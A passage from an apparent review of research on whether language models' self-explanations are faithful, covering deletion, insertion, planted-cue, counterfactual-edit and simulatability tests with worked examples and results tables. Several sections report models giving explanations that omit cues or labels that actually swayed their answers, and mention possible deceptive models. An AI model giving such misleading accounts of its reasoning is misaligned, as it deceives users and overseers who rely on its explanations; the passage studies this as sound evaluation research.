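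In some of these tests, researchers choose what to edit based on the model's explanation. If the model lists "awful" as its reason, they remove "awful". In others, they edit the input first and then check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

### Deleting the words the model lists

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, applied ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness metrics to ChatGPT, using 100 sentences from film reviews. They had no access to the model's probabilities, so they told it to give its confidence from 0 to 1, along with an importance score for every word. The scores came before the prediction in one version of the prompt and after it in the other.

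They compared these self-explanations with LIME and with occlusion, a masking method that deletes one word at a time.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, scores first | Sufficiency, scores first | Comprehensiveness, prediction first | Sufficiency, prediction first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

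The self-explanations did about as well as LIME and took far less computation. LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes for each explanation. The three methods scored similarly but often disagreed about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that the test may not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods may be mediocre.

Their other results favour the first possibility. Deleting a single word left ChatGPT's stated confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words when the scores came first, and for 54.5% when the prediction came first. In one example, the model gave 0.90 to a sentence that called a film one of the greatest family-oriented fantasy adventures ever. Several deletions reduced the sentence to "One of the, movies", which the model still gave 0.80. A deletion test can't rank explanations well if deleting words hardly changes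 the output.

The importance scores were just as coarse. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but when the model gave its scores first, it used an average of only 2.72 different values per sentence, mostly round numbers such as 0.5. When the researchers showed it examples with finer scores, it copied them. For instance, if "the" scored 0.163 in an example, the model tended to give "the" the same score in a new sentence. Huang and colleagues object that a model that imitates someone else's explanations is not reporting its own reasoning.

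Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, designed a test that needs no confidence values:

1. The model classifies a text as positive, negative, neutral or unknown.
2. It lists the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment.
3. The researchers replace those words with a mark that means "redacted".
4. In a new session, the model classifies the redacted text. The explanation passes if the model can no longer determine the sentiment.

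The "unknown" option gives the model a sensible answer when the evidence has been removed. Huang and colleagues instead told ChatGPT to do its best with what remained, because otherwise it sometimes refused to answer. The new session matters because a model that can see its earlier explanation might change its answer just to fit the conversation.

Madsen and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions about stories, and pairs of sentences. The largest model, Llama 2 70B, gave faithful word lists only for the sentence pairs and the simpler set of stories, in which just two words matter for each answer. On film reviews, the much smaller Mistral 7B did far better than the others. No model was reliable across the tasks, so a good result on one task is little reason to trust the model's explanations on another.

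*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) used a stricter version of the test. The model could list only one word, and the explanation passed only if redacting that word changed the answer. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 14.0% of explanations passed on tweets, 17.7% on sentence pairs and 18.5% on news stories. When the model could list any number of words, 23.4% passed on the tweets.

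The other words may still have been relevant despite these low rates. If redacting "hate" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.55, the word mattered, but the explanation fails because the answer stays the same.

A pass shows that the listed words were necessary for the answer, at least in that text. As with ERASER's scores, a pass means little if the list is very long. A failure refutes the claim that the model needed those words for its answer. It does not show that the model is incapable of a faithful explanation, because a differently worded request might have produced one. Madsen and colleagues therefore consider failures less informative than passes about what a model can do. But they treat even one wording that produces unfaithful explanations as a serious problem, because ordinary users see only the answer to their own request.

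*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to sentences instead of words. Its models read transcripts of 15-minute segments of mathematics lessons and rated the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. Nine language models each picked ten sentences as the most influential on the rating. For smaller models fine-tuned for the task, such as BERT, the researchers chose the sentences with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the parts of the input according to how much each contributes in combination with the others. They then deleted the ten sentences one at a time.

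Deleting a sentence that Qwen3 235B had picked itself moved the language model's rating by an average of 0.039 points, the largest average change. With sentences picked by SHAP, the largest was 0.033, for BERT. Deleting random sentences of similar length produced averages close to zero (−0.004 and 0.008), so both methods had found sentences that affected the rating.

Bueno and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' rankings. The averages across all the models they tested provide little support for this, at 0.018 for SHAP and 0.017 for the self-chosen sentences. The average also reflects only the net change, so if one deleted sentence had raised the rating and another had lowered it by the same amount, their effects would cancel out even though both sentences were important.

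Swapping the sentences between models gave better evidence. Deleting the sentence that SHAP ranked highest for a small model often changed a language model's rating sharply, while deleting the language models' choices had little effect on the small models. SHAP's ten sentences and a language model's ten typically had only one or two in common. However, SHAP was explaining the small models, and the rankings were explaining the language models, so part of the disagreement may arise because the models relied on different sentences. A direct comparison would apply SHAP to the same language model that ranked the sentences.

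### Inserting a word

A deletion test can check only the words an explanation mentions. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tests for influences that an explanation omits by inserting a word into the input. If the answer changes, the word evidently influenced it, and the new explanation should mention that word.

Suppose a model is given the sentences "A woman is reading in a park" and "A woman is outdoors", and answers that the first implies the second. Someone changes the second sentence to "A tall woman is outdoors", and the model now answers that the first sentence does not show whether the second is true. A faithful explanation should refer to the woman's height. If the model instead writes that people can read indoors, its explanation fails the test.

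Such a failure is good but not conclusive evidence of an omission. The new word could have changed how the model processed "park", in which case an explanation about the park might be accurate. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because an explanation that repeats the whole input will mention every inserted word, whether or not it had any influence.

The test also excludes every insertion that leaves the answer unchanged, however much it alters the probabilities. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, address both problems by measuring the correlation between how far each insertion shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention influential words more often than others.

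The table shows a hypothetical example with five insertions into a film review, which the model originally classified as positive with a probability of 0.90. With two labels, the shift is the change in that probability.

| Inserted word | Probability of "positive" | Shift | Mentioned in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.40 | 0.50 | yes |
| slow | 0.60 | 0.30 | yes |
| long | 0.80 | 0.10 | no |
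| French | 0.85 | 0.05 | yes |
| recent | 0.95 | 0.05 | no |

Let *s* be the shift and *m* be 1 for a mention and 0 otherwise. The average shift is 0.20 and the average of *m* is 0.6. The correlation is

*r = Σ(s − 0.20)(m − 0.6) / √[Σ(s − 0.20)² · Σ(m − 0.6)²] = 0.25 / √(0.155 × 1.2) = 0.58*

The original test would use only "dull", the one word that changed the answer, and the explanations would score 100%. In the correlational test, mentioning "slow" also raises the score, and mentioning "French" lowers it. If the explanations had mentioned all five words, they would still score 100% on the original test, but the correlation would be undefined because *m* would never vary. A model therefore can't do well on the correlational test just by mentioning everything.

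Mayne and colleagues object that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural text. Adding "tall" to "A woman is outdoors" produces an ordinary sentence, but adding a random adjective to a medical record may produce nonsense, and the model's response to nonsense may reveal little about how it handles real records.

### Planting a cue

Another test adds a hint about the answer itself, such as "I think the answer is (A)". Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) made this approach well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The basic procedure is as follows:

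1. Ask the model a question without the cue.
2. Ask it again with the cue.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the one the cue suggests.
4. Count how many of the explanations mention the cue.

Turpin and colleagues found that the chain of thought often omitted the cue and gave other reasons for the suggested answer. In a 2025 Anthropic report, Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of test to reasoning models. Doi and colleagues cite the report as evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones, although the reasoning models still did not mention most of the hints they had used.

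A failure on this test is easier to interpret than one on a deletion test because the researchers know what they added. They largely control the true cause of the answer, as Bastings and colleagues did by planting shortcuts in training data. They still have to allow for chance, since some answers would have changed on a second attempt without any cue. A pass is evidence only about the planted cue, and a model that reports following a conspicuous hint may still omit influences that nobody planted, such as a patient's sex or a writer's dialect.

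Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use cues to test language models as judges. Each judge compares two summaries of a document, one written by a language model and one extracted from the document by an older method. The summaries stay the same while the labels attached to them change:

- no labels at all;
- correct labels that say how each summary was made;
- the same labels swapped;
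- a credible badge that carries no information;
- swapped labels, followed by the correct ones.

If the verdict changes with the labels, the judge is responding to something other than the text. Tapwal and colleagues also look at cases where the verdict stays the same and measure how much the explanation changes:

*drift = (1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations) / 2*

The drift is 0 if the numerical representations of the two explanations point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A judge could prefer the first summary in both conditions but praise its accuracy when it is labeled as a language model's work and its brevity when the labels are swapped. The text and the verdict are the same in both conditions, so at most one of those reasons can fully explain the verdict, unless the label changed the judge's reasoning without changing its conclusion.

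They report that labels and badges often affected the judges' decisions and explanations. The effect was much weaker when a judge had to write notes on each summary, with supporting quotations, and then score the summaries using only those notes. This procedure makes the judge more reliable, but a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. If a label changes the verdict, a faithful explanation should also change and should mention the label.

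### Changing a whole concept

Editing a single word is often not enough to change a concept in the input. A medical question may convey a patient's age through a number, a mention of retirement and the phrase "elderly woman". *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) therefore changes a concept wherever it appears. It estimates how much each concept affects the model's answers and compares that effect with how often the explanations cite the concept as a reason. If changing the patient's sex often changes the diagnosis but the explanations cite only the symptoms, they are unfaithful because they omit a factor that affects the patient's diagnosis.

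This test can reveal a pattern across many questions, which is more useful to an auditor than a single missing word. But it can miss concepts that work in combination. In the earlier credit example, changing only the debts or only the missed payments doesn't change the refusal, so neither would appear to matter.

Mayne and colleagues criticise the method for varying one concept at a time, and report that it produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer records. They avoid this problem in their own data by using real records that differ in up to two features.

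Mayne and colleagues found little evidence that models conceal sensitive influences in particular, although studies they cite, including Matton's, suggest that models may be less faithful where their training rewards them for misrepresenting their reasons. When models predicted people's income, highly misleading explanations were about 40% more common if a person's education differed between the two records, whereas differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter most for the task.

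### Asking for the edit that would change the answer

Researchers can also ask the model itself for an edit that would reverse its answer. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 70B rejects a candidate for a senior software job. Asked to change the CV by no more than five words so that it would accept the candidate, the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. In a new session, it accepts the candidate based on the edited CV, so the explanation passes the test. The explanation shows that this change would have been enough, but not whether a change to the candidate's work experience would also have worked.

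The explanation is useful only if the edit is small. Another of their examples is a review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The reviewer calls the film awful, says it seems to be set in America, and complains about Ned's Irish accent. Llama 2 70B was asked to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, but it wrote an almost entirely new one that recommended the film. The model then classified the new review as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful, though it does not show which of the original complaints mattered.

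*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, examines this trade-off. The models usually managed to change their own answers, but with edits far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models tended to change too little, and the answer stayed the same. We would expect this from a model that can write a positive review but cannot predict how much editing would change its own classification from negative to positive.

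*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports more encouraging results for models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The passages the models highlighted correlated well with human judgments but did not always describe the models' decisions fully or accurately. The edits the models proposed could be highly faithful, provided someone checked each one, which is easy because it takes only one more run of the model.

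Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. They used the movie reviews and e-SNLI pairs from ERASER, and measured three properties of each edit:

- whether it changed the model's answer;
- how close the edited text was to the original, calculated as 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text;
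- the share of the changes that fell inside passages people had highlighted as evidence.

For example, if a model makes five changes to a review and four of them are inside human highlights, the last measure is 0.8.

Larger models were much better at changing their own answers. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with a gain of about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their edits inside the human highlights (a correlation of 0.78). The edited texts generally stayed close to the originals, and this closeness depended much less on model size. That is a better result than *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* would suggest, but Kalyvas and colleagues do not claim that the edits were the smallest that would work.

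They attribute the improvement to larger models being better at identifying the evidence behind their own decisions. But larger models may just be better at editing. A model that turns a negative review into a clearly positive one will change the answer of almost any competent classifier, including itself, even if it can't identify the evidence behind its own decisions. Researchers could separate these two possibilities by testing whether a model's edits change its own answers more often than equally small edits by another model do. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison for written explanations and found an advantage for the model's own, so the same may be true of edits.

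Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and matched the human highlights better, but they changed the model's answer less often. Judging the explanations by their resemblance to human ones would therefore have favored the less faithful prompt.

### Whether consistency is enough

Every test in this section compares a model's outputs with one another. Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests therefore measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the process that produced the answer, and two outputs can agree without revealing anything about that process.

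Madsen and colleagues describe how this could happen. A model may have learned both how people classify reviews and how they would edit a review to reverse its sentiment. If it imitates both well enough, its edits will change its own classifications without it using any information about itself. Madsen and colleagues count such an explanation as faithful because it correctly predicts the model's behaviour, but Parcalabescu and Frank consider this a mistake.

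The disagreement matters less for some explanations than for others. "Without these words I could not have determined the sentiment" is a claim about behaviour, so rerunning the model without the words is a fair test of it. None of these edits can confirm a claim about the model's process, such as "I first weighed the acting against the plot". Most free-text explanations contain both kinds of claim. Madsen and colleagues limit their test to explanations that make a checkable claim, and see no reason to trust free-form explanations that cannot be checked this way.

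The objection also applies mainly to explanations that pass the test. If a model's explanation lists a word as necessary but the model gives the same answer without it, that claim is wrong whatever happened inside the network. Consistency is a minimum requirement, and many of the explanations in these studies did not meet it.

### What happens to the three assumptions

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to the tests for a different reason, which is that language models violate the three assumptions behind them.

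They object to the model assumption (that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way) because a language model may give different answers and explanations on two runs of the same input. None of the tests above depends on comparing two models, but random variation can still distort their results. Suppose redacting a word changes the answer in 14% of cases. If 8% of the answers would have changed on a second run anyway, the word made much less difference than it seemed to. Researchers can measure this variation by rerunning the unedited input. Huang's and Doi's groups avoided the problem by always taking the most probable next token, which makes the output repeatable but shows only one of the ways the model might respond to a user.

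The prediction assumption is that similar inputs lead to similar decisions only if the reasoning is similar. Language models' sensitivity to wording is a problem for this assumption. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change an answer, which strengthens the older objection that a deletion may change the answer only because it disturbs the text. Random deletions are again a suitable control, and they had little effect on average in the experiment by Bueno and colleagues. The problem varies between models. ChatGPT in 2023 responded too little to deletions, and rewording the requests made little difference to Llama 2 70B's results in most of Madsen's tests.

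The linearity assumption is that each part of the input contributes independently to the model's answer. The objection to it is that a model may also use background knowledge. It may still call a review negative after every negative word has been deleted, perhaps because it recognises the film. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that deletion tests are unreliable for language models, but they concede that an unchanged answer can be evidence against the explanation. If the model would have given the same answer without the word "awful", the explanation should not have presented that word as indispensable.

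Both points can hold. The model may have used "awful" when the word was there and relied on its knowledge of the film when it was not. The deletion test then correctly refutes the claim that the word was necessary, but not the claim that the model used it. A researcher has to decide whether to treat the explanation as a claim about necessity or about use. It helps to ask the model explicitly for one of them, as Madsen et al. did by requesting words without which the sentiment could not be determined. Their test also removes all the listed words together, so it doesn't require each word to have an independent effect.

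A model may also treat artificial text differently, which is harder to control. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that it may refuse to answer or may favour text that it wrote itself. Such favouritism would affect tests in which a model proposes an edit and then judges the result. One way to check for it would be to have a second model reword the edited text before the first model judges it.

### Cues that no longer change the answer

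Mayne and colleagues raise a different objection, which they call the *vanishing signal problem*. Cue tests work only when a cue misleads the model. They expect more capable models to stop following irrelevant cues, which would leave nothing to measure.

Suppose a cue changes a model's answers to 200 of 1,000 questions, and its explanations mention the cue in 50 of those cases. The rate is 25%, and a standard margin of error puts the true rate between about 19% and 32%. If a later model changes only 10 answers and mentions the cue in three of those cases, its rate is 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. These results can't show whether the later model is more faithful. The 10 questions might also be unusually hard, so that the model had little besides the cue to base its answers on.

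Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated tests of reasoning faithfulness at the time. Their alternative, normalised simulatability gain, measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers, so it does not depend on the model making mistakes.

The judges that Tapwal and colleagues tested still responded to labels, so the signal has not disappeared everywhere. Cues may remain useful where there is no clearly correct answer, as in a comparison of two acceptable summaries, because a capable model has less reason to reject the suggestion. A model that ignores a cue has passed a useful test of whether irrelevant information affects its decisions, but its explanations of those decisions remain untested.

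### Links with earlier rationale research

Some of these studies build explicitly on the older literature. Kalyvas and colleagues use ERASER's texts and human highlights. Huang and colleagues take their two main measures from ERASER. They also follow Camburu's work on e-SNLI in having the model either explain before predicting or predict before explaining. Bueno and colleagues cite ERASER as a precedent for deletion. Camburu co-authored the papers that introduced the word-insertion test and its correlational successor.

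In other cases the connection is less direct. Madsen and colleagues cite e-SNLI as an example of human explanations that should not be used to explain a model. They trace deletion tests to other work and do not cite ERASER. Doi and colleagues do not cite ERASER either, although their main measure depends on removing the words an explanation lists. Both groups take their understanding of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg. Tapwal and colleagues discuss the faithfulness of explanations mainly through the studies of chain of thought by Turpin, Chen and Lanham.

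### Training a model to pass

Madsen and colleagues suggested training models to explain themselves more faithfully, then testing them on a kind of explanation they had not practised. Doi and colleagues did this with two versions of Tulu 2, an open model based on Llama 2. The difficulty is that nobody can write the correct explanations for the training data, so the researchers estimated them from the model's behaviour. For each word *w* in a text, they computed

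*influence of w = p(predicted label | text) − p(predicted label | text with w redacted)*

They used the most influential word to create three kinds of explanation. For "I hate waking up early", classified as negative, the model should list "hate", redact "hate", or replace it with a word such as "love" to reverse the answer. Each model learned one kind of explanation from 50,000 examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities.

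The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed before and after training for the 13-billion-parameter version. Each explanation could list, redact or change only one word, and it passed if the edit changed the model's answer.

| Explanation | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| List a word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Redact a word | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
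| Replace a word | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

The pass rate rose in 15 of 18 comparisons across both model sizes. Training on the correct labels alone usually improved the explanations little or made them worse, so extra practice at the classification task does not explain the gains.

The rates after training look low partly because redacting one word often doesn't change the model's answer. When the researchers redacted the most influential word in each of a sample of tweets, the 13-billion-parameter model's answer changed only 30.4% of the time. With two possible labels, redacting any other single word could not have changed the answer more often, so a pass rate of 25.5% is fairly close to the maximum.

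The improvement carried over to other tasks better for some kinds of explanation than for others. Training the larger model to list words for tweets raised its pass rate by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. Training on those tasks directly had raised it by 12.2 and 9.6 points, so roughly half the benefit transferred. Models trained to redact or replace words did poorly on tasks they hadn't been trained on.

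Training also transferred somewhat between kinds of explanation. Models trained only to list influential words became better at redacting and replacing words in tweets. This is encouraging because listing a word and rewriting a sentence look quite different, but all three kinds of training example start from the same influential word. The listing and redaction tests also remove words exactly as the researchers did to find that word. A model could improve on all three by learning which words tend to change answers, without learning anything about how it reaches its own answers.

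Doi and colleagues looked for such a habit by checking which words the trained model chose. It chose words such as "not" and "hate" for tweets and "Iraq" and "Google" for news stories, so it was evidently not repeating a fixed list. However, another simple rule, "choose the word most typical of the topic", would produce the same pattern.

Training also changed the classifier whose decisions the explanations describe. Doi and colleagues say that accuracy did not change significantly, but in their results the larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after it learned to list words. Redacting a word probably changes a less certain classifier's decision more easily, which would raise the pass rate without improving the explanations. This cannot explain all of the gains, because on tweets the pass rate rose even though accuracy also rose, from 71.2% to 78.8%. Testing the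 original and trained models' explanations on one frozen classifier would help to separate the two effects.

The method does not extend easily to chains of thought. A training example would need a series of steps that each influence the later steps and the answer. Doi and colleagues consider such examples inherently difficult to construct.

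## Testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model

An explanation can pass an editing test and still be of little use to its reader. Researchers can test its usefulness directly by showing it to an observer, either a person or another model, and asking the observer to predict the explained model's outputs. The model is simulatable to the extent that these predictions are correct. By this standard, an explanation is good if it makes the predictions more accurate.

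*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

An explanation can pass a forward simulation test for the wrong reasons. One CoS-E question is about what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard, with "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion" as the options. A model chose "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. An observer could identify the model's answer from this explanation without reading the question, a problem called label leakage. The observer might also have guessed the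 model's answer from the question alone, in which case the explanation contributed nothing.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, designed a score that accounts for both problems. They do not treat leakage as a fault, since a good reason usually points to its conclusion. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer, so discarding every leaking explanation would leave very few to test.

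Their observer is a T5 model, trained to predict the outputs of the model under test. It predicts each output three times: from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. The gain for one example is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average the gains separately for the two groups and then take the midpoint:

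*LAS = ½ · (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)*

Here is a made-up example with 100 explanations:

| Explanations | Number | Predicted correctly from input alone | Predicted correctly with explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 11 | −0.05 |

The observer is right 91 times with the explanations and 72 times without them, so the plain gain is 0.19. The leakage-adjusted score is ½ · (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.10. It is lower because the non-leaking explanations, which slightly reduce the observer's accuracy, get half the weight instead of a fifth.

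The adjustment is only partial, because an explanation that just states the answer still produces a gain in the leaking group whenever the observer would have predicted wrongly from the input alone. The score also becomes unreliable when nearly every explanation leaks, because the few that do not leak then determine half of its value.

Hase and colleagues used T5 to rebuild Camburu's system, in which a single network predicts the label and explains it, and Rajani's, in which a classifier reads an explanation written beforehand. They added a version of Camburu's design whose explanations do not depend on the predicted label, and a system much like Kumar and Talukdar's, which writes an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one. The table gives each leakage-adjusted score with its 95% margin of error, followed by the observer's plain accuracy. For human explanations, the observer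 predicts the label that people gave.

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI: adjusted score | e-SNLI: accuracy (%) | CoS-E: adjusted score | CoS-E: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 98.4 | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 90.1 |
| One network, explains its label | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 99.97 | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 92.3 |
| One network, explains without its label | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 93.7 | −7.1 ± 3.6 | 81.1 |
| Explanation first, then classifier | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 93.9 | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 82.2 |
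| Explanation for every answer | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 99.8 | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 88.5 |

Camburu's design would rank first on CoS-E by plain accuracy, ahead of people, but its adjusted score is indistinguishable from zero. The system that explains every answer comes close to the human scores on both datasets. BLEU, which measures shared wording, did not correlate with the adjusted score.

Three of the researchers then played the observer on 600 examples. Their judgments of leakage agreed fairly well with T5's (a correlation of 0.53), but their gains from the explanations agreed much less (0.29). In 159 of the examples, the explanation had turned T5's wrong prediction into a right one. It did the same for the researchers in only 50 of these, and in 104 it made no difference to them, perhaps because it repeated what they already knew.

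Hase and colleagues also paid crowd workers to rate explanations on a five-point scale. The ratings did not track the adjusted score, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Researchers who relied on such ratings would tend to choose explanations that lead clearly to the answer, whether or not they add anything to the question.

### Predicting the answer to a different question

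Leakage matters much less if the observer has to predict the model's answer to a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this test, called counterfactual simulation, to free-text explanations. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

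GPT-4 did something similar. It answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, for religious reasons. But it then answered no when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. Chen and colleagues consider the first explanation coherent and factually correct, so a plausibility rating would not have exposed the inconsistency.

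They had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Observers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, using common sense where the explanation was silent, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it implied none. Two scores follow:

- Precision is the share of the remaining questions to which the model gives the implied answer. If six questions remain and the model gives the implied answer to five, precision is 0.83.
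- Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of those questions. "All birds can fly" has implications for more varied questions than "eagles can fly".

With people as observers, precision on yes-or-no questions that require several facts was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 was the observer and precision ranged from 85% to 93%. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than an explanation written afterwards. To check the method, the researchers made the models justify answers they had not chosen, and precision dropped from 83.4% to 38.2%.

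Precision was almost uncorrelated with plausibility (0.012), although the raters agreed moderately well about which explanations were plausible (0.388). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, because the study did not test how well observers predict the model's answers without explanations. If a model tends to give the same answer to related questions, an observer could predict most of its answers from the first one. Some errors may also have little to do with the explanation. Mayne and colleagues criticise an example from the study in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the new question compares a pea with a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer must know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

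### Measuring the gain on real records

Mayne and colleagues combined Chen's counterfactual questions with the before-and-after comparison from Hase's group. Their research therefore descends directly from the older rationale literature, since Hase's group had developed its score on e-SNLI and CoS-E. Mayne and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of similar real records from each of seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, employees leaving a company, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For each pair:

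1. The model under test answers a yes-or-no question about the first record and explains its answer.
2. Five predictor models see the first record, the answer and the second record, and each predicts the model's answer for the second.
3. The predictors try again with the explanation.
4. The model under test answers for the second record, which shows which predictions were right.

The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

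*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33, which means the predictors made a third fewer errors with the explanations. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is half as large but gives a gain of 0.50, because there were fewer errors to remove. A negative gain means the predictors did better without the explanations.

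All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows six of them. The last column gives the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Normalised gain (%) | All predictors wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
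| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Very small models gave the worst self-explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. More reasoning before the answer helped little or not at all. For the Qwen models, the explanation addressed to the user was more informative than the chain of thought, which was over five times as long and may have made the relevant points harder to find.

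Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column highly misleading. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. However, a case can meet the definition even if every predictor would also have been wrong without the explanation, so the column probably includes some answers that were simply hard to predict.

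Chance variation in the models' answers also limits the gain. For Qwen 3 32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has some other cause.

The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4%. A developer would therefore learn little from the overall average about whether to trust a model's explanations on ethical questions.

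### How much comes from self-knowledge

Explanations could also help by correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes. When the model gave the same answer for both records, predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With an explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. The two strongest predictors made this mistake least often, and explanations raised their accuracy by about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Any sensible explanation might have had some of this effect.

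Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family and left out predictors related to either model.

| Family | Gain from own explanation (%) | Gain from another family's explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
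| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

The model's own explanation was better in every family, and none of the margins of error includes zero. Mayne and colleagues attribute this advantage to self-knowledge, but it is small. Roughly nine-tenths of the gain was available from a model that could know nothing about the explained model except its answer. Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from access to their own chain of thought. The Gemma models, which do not produce one, had the smallest advantage, at 1.7 points.

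Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that such an average is not enough for safety-critical uses, where the worst cases matter. The models also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results may not apply to deceptive models.

### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Predicting answers about tabular records is also easier than predicting behaviour in an ordinary conversation, because records can differ only in a few listed features. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour whose cause nobody had chosen in advance. They ran models mostly on real users' prompts, had another model pick out surprising responses, and tested 5 to 15 edits to each prompt to find what had caused the response.

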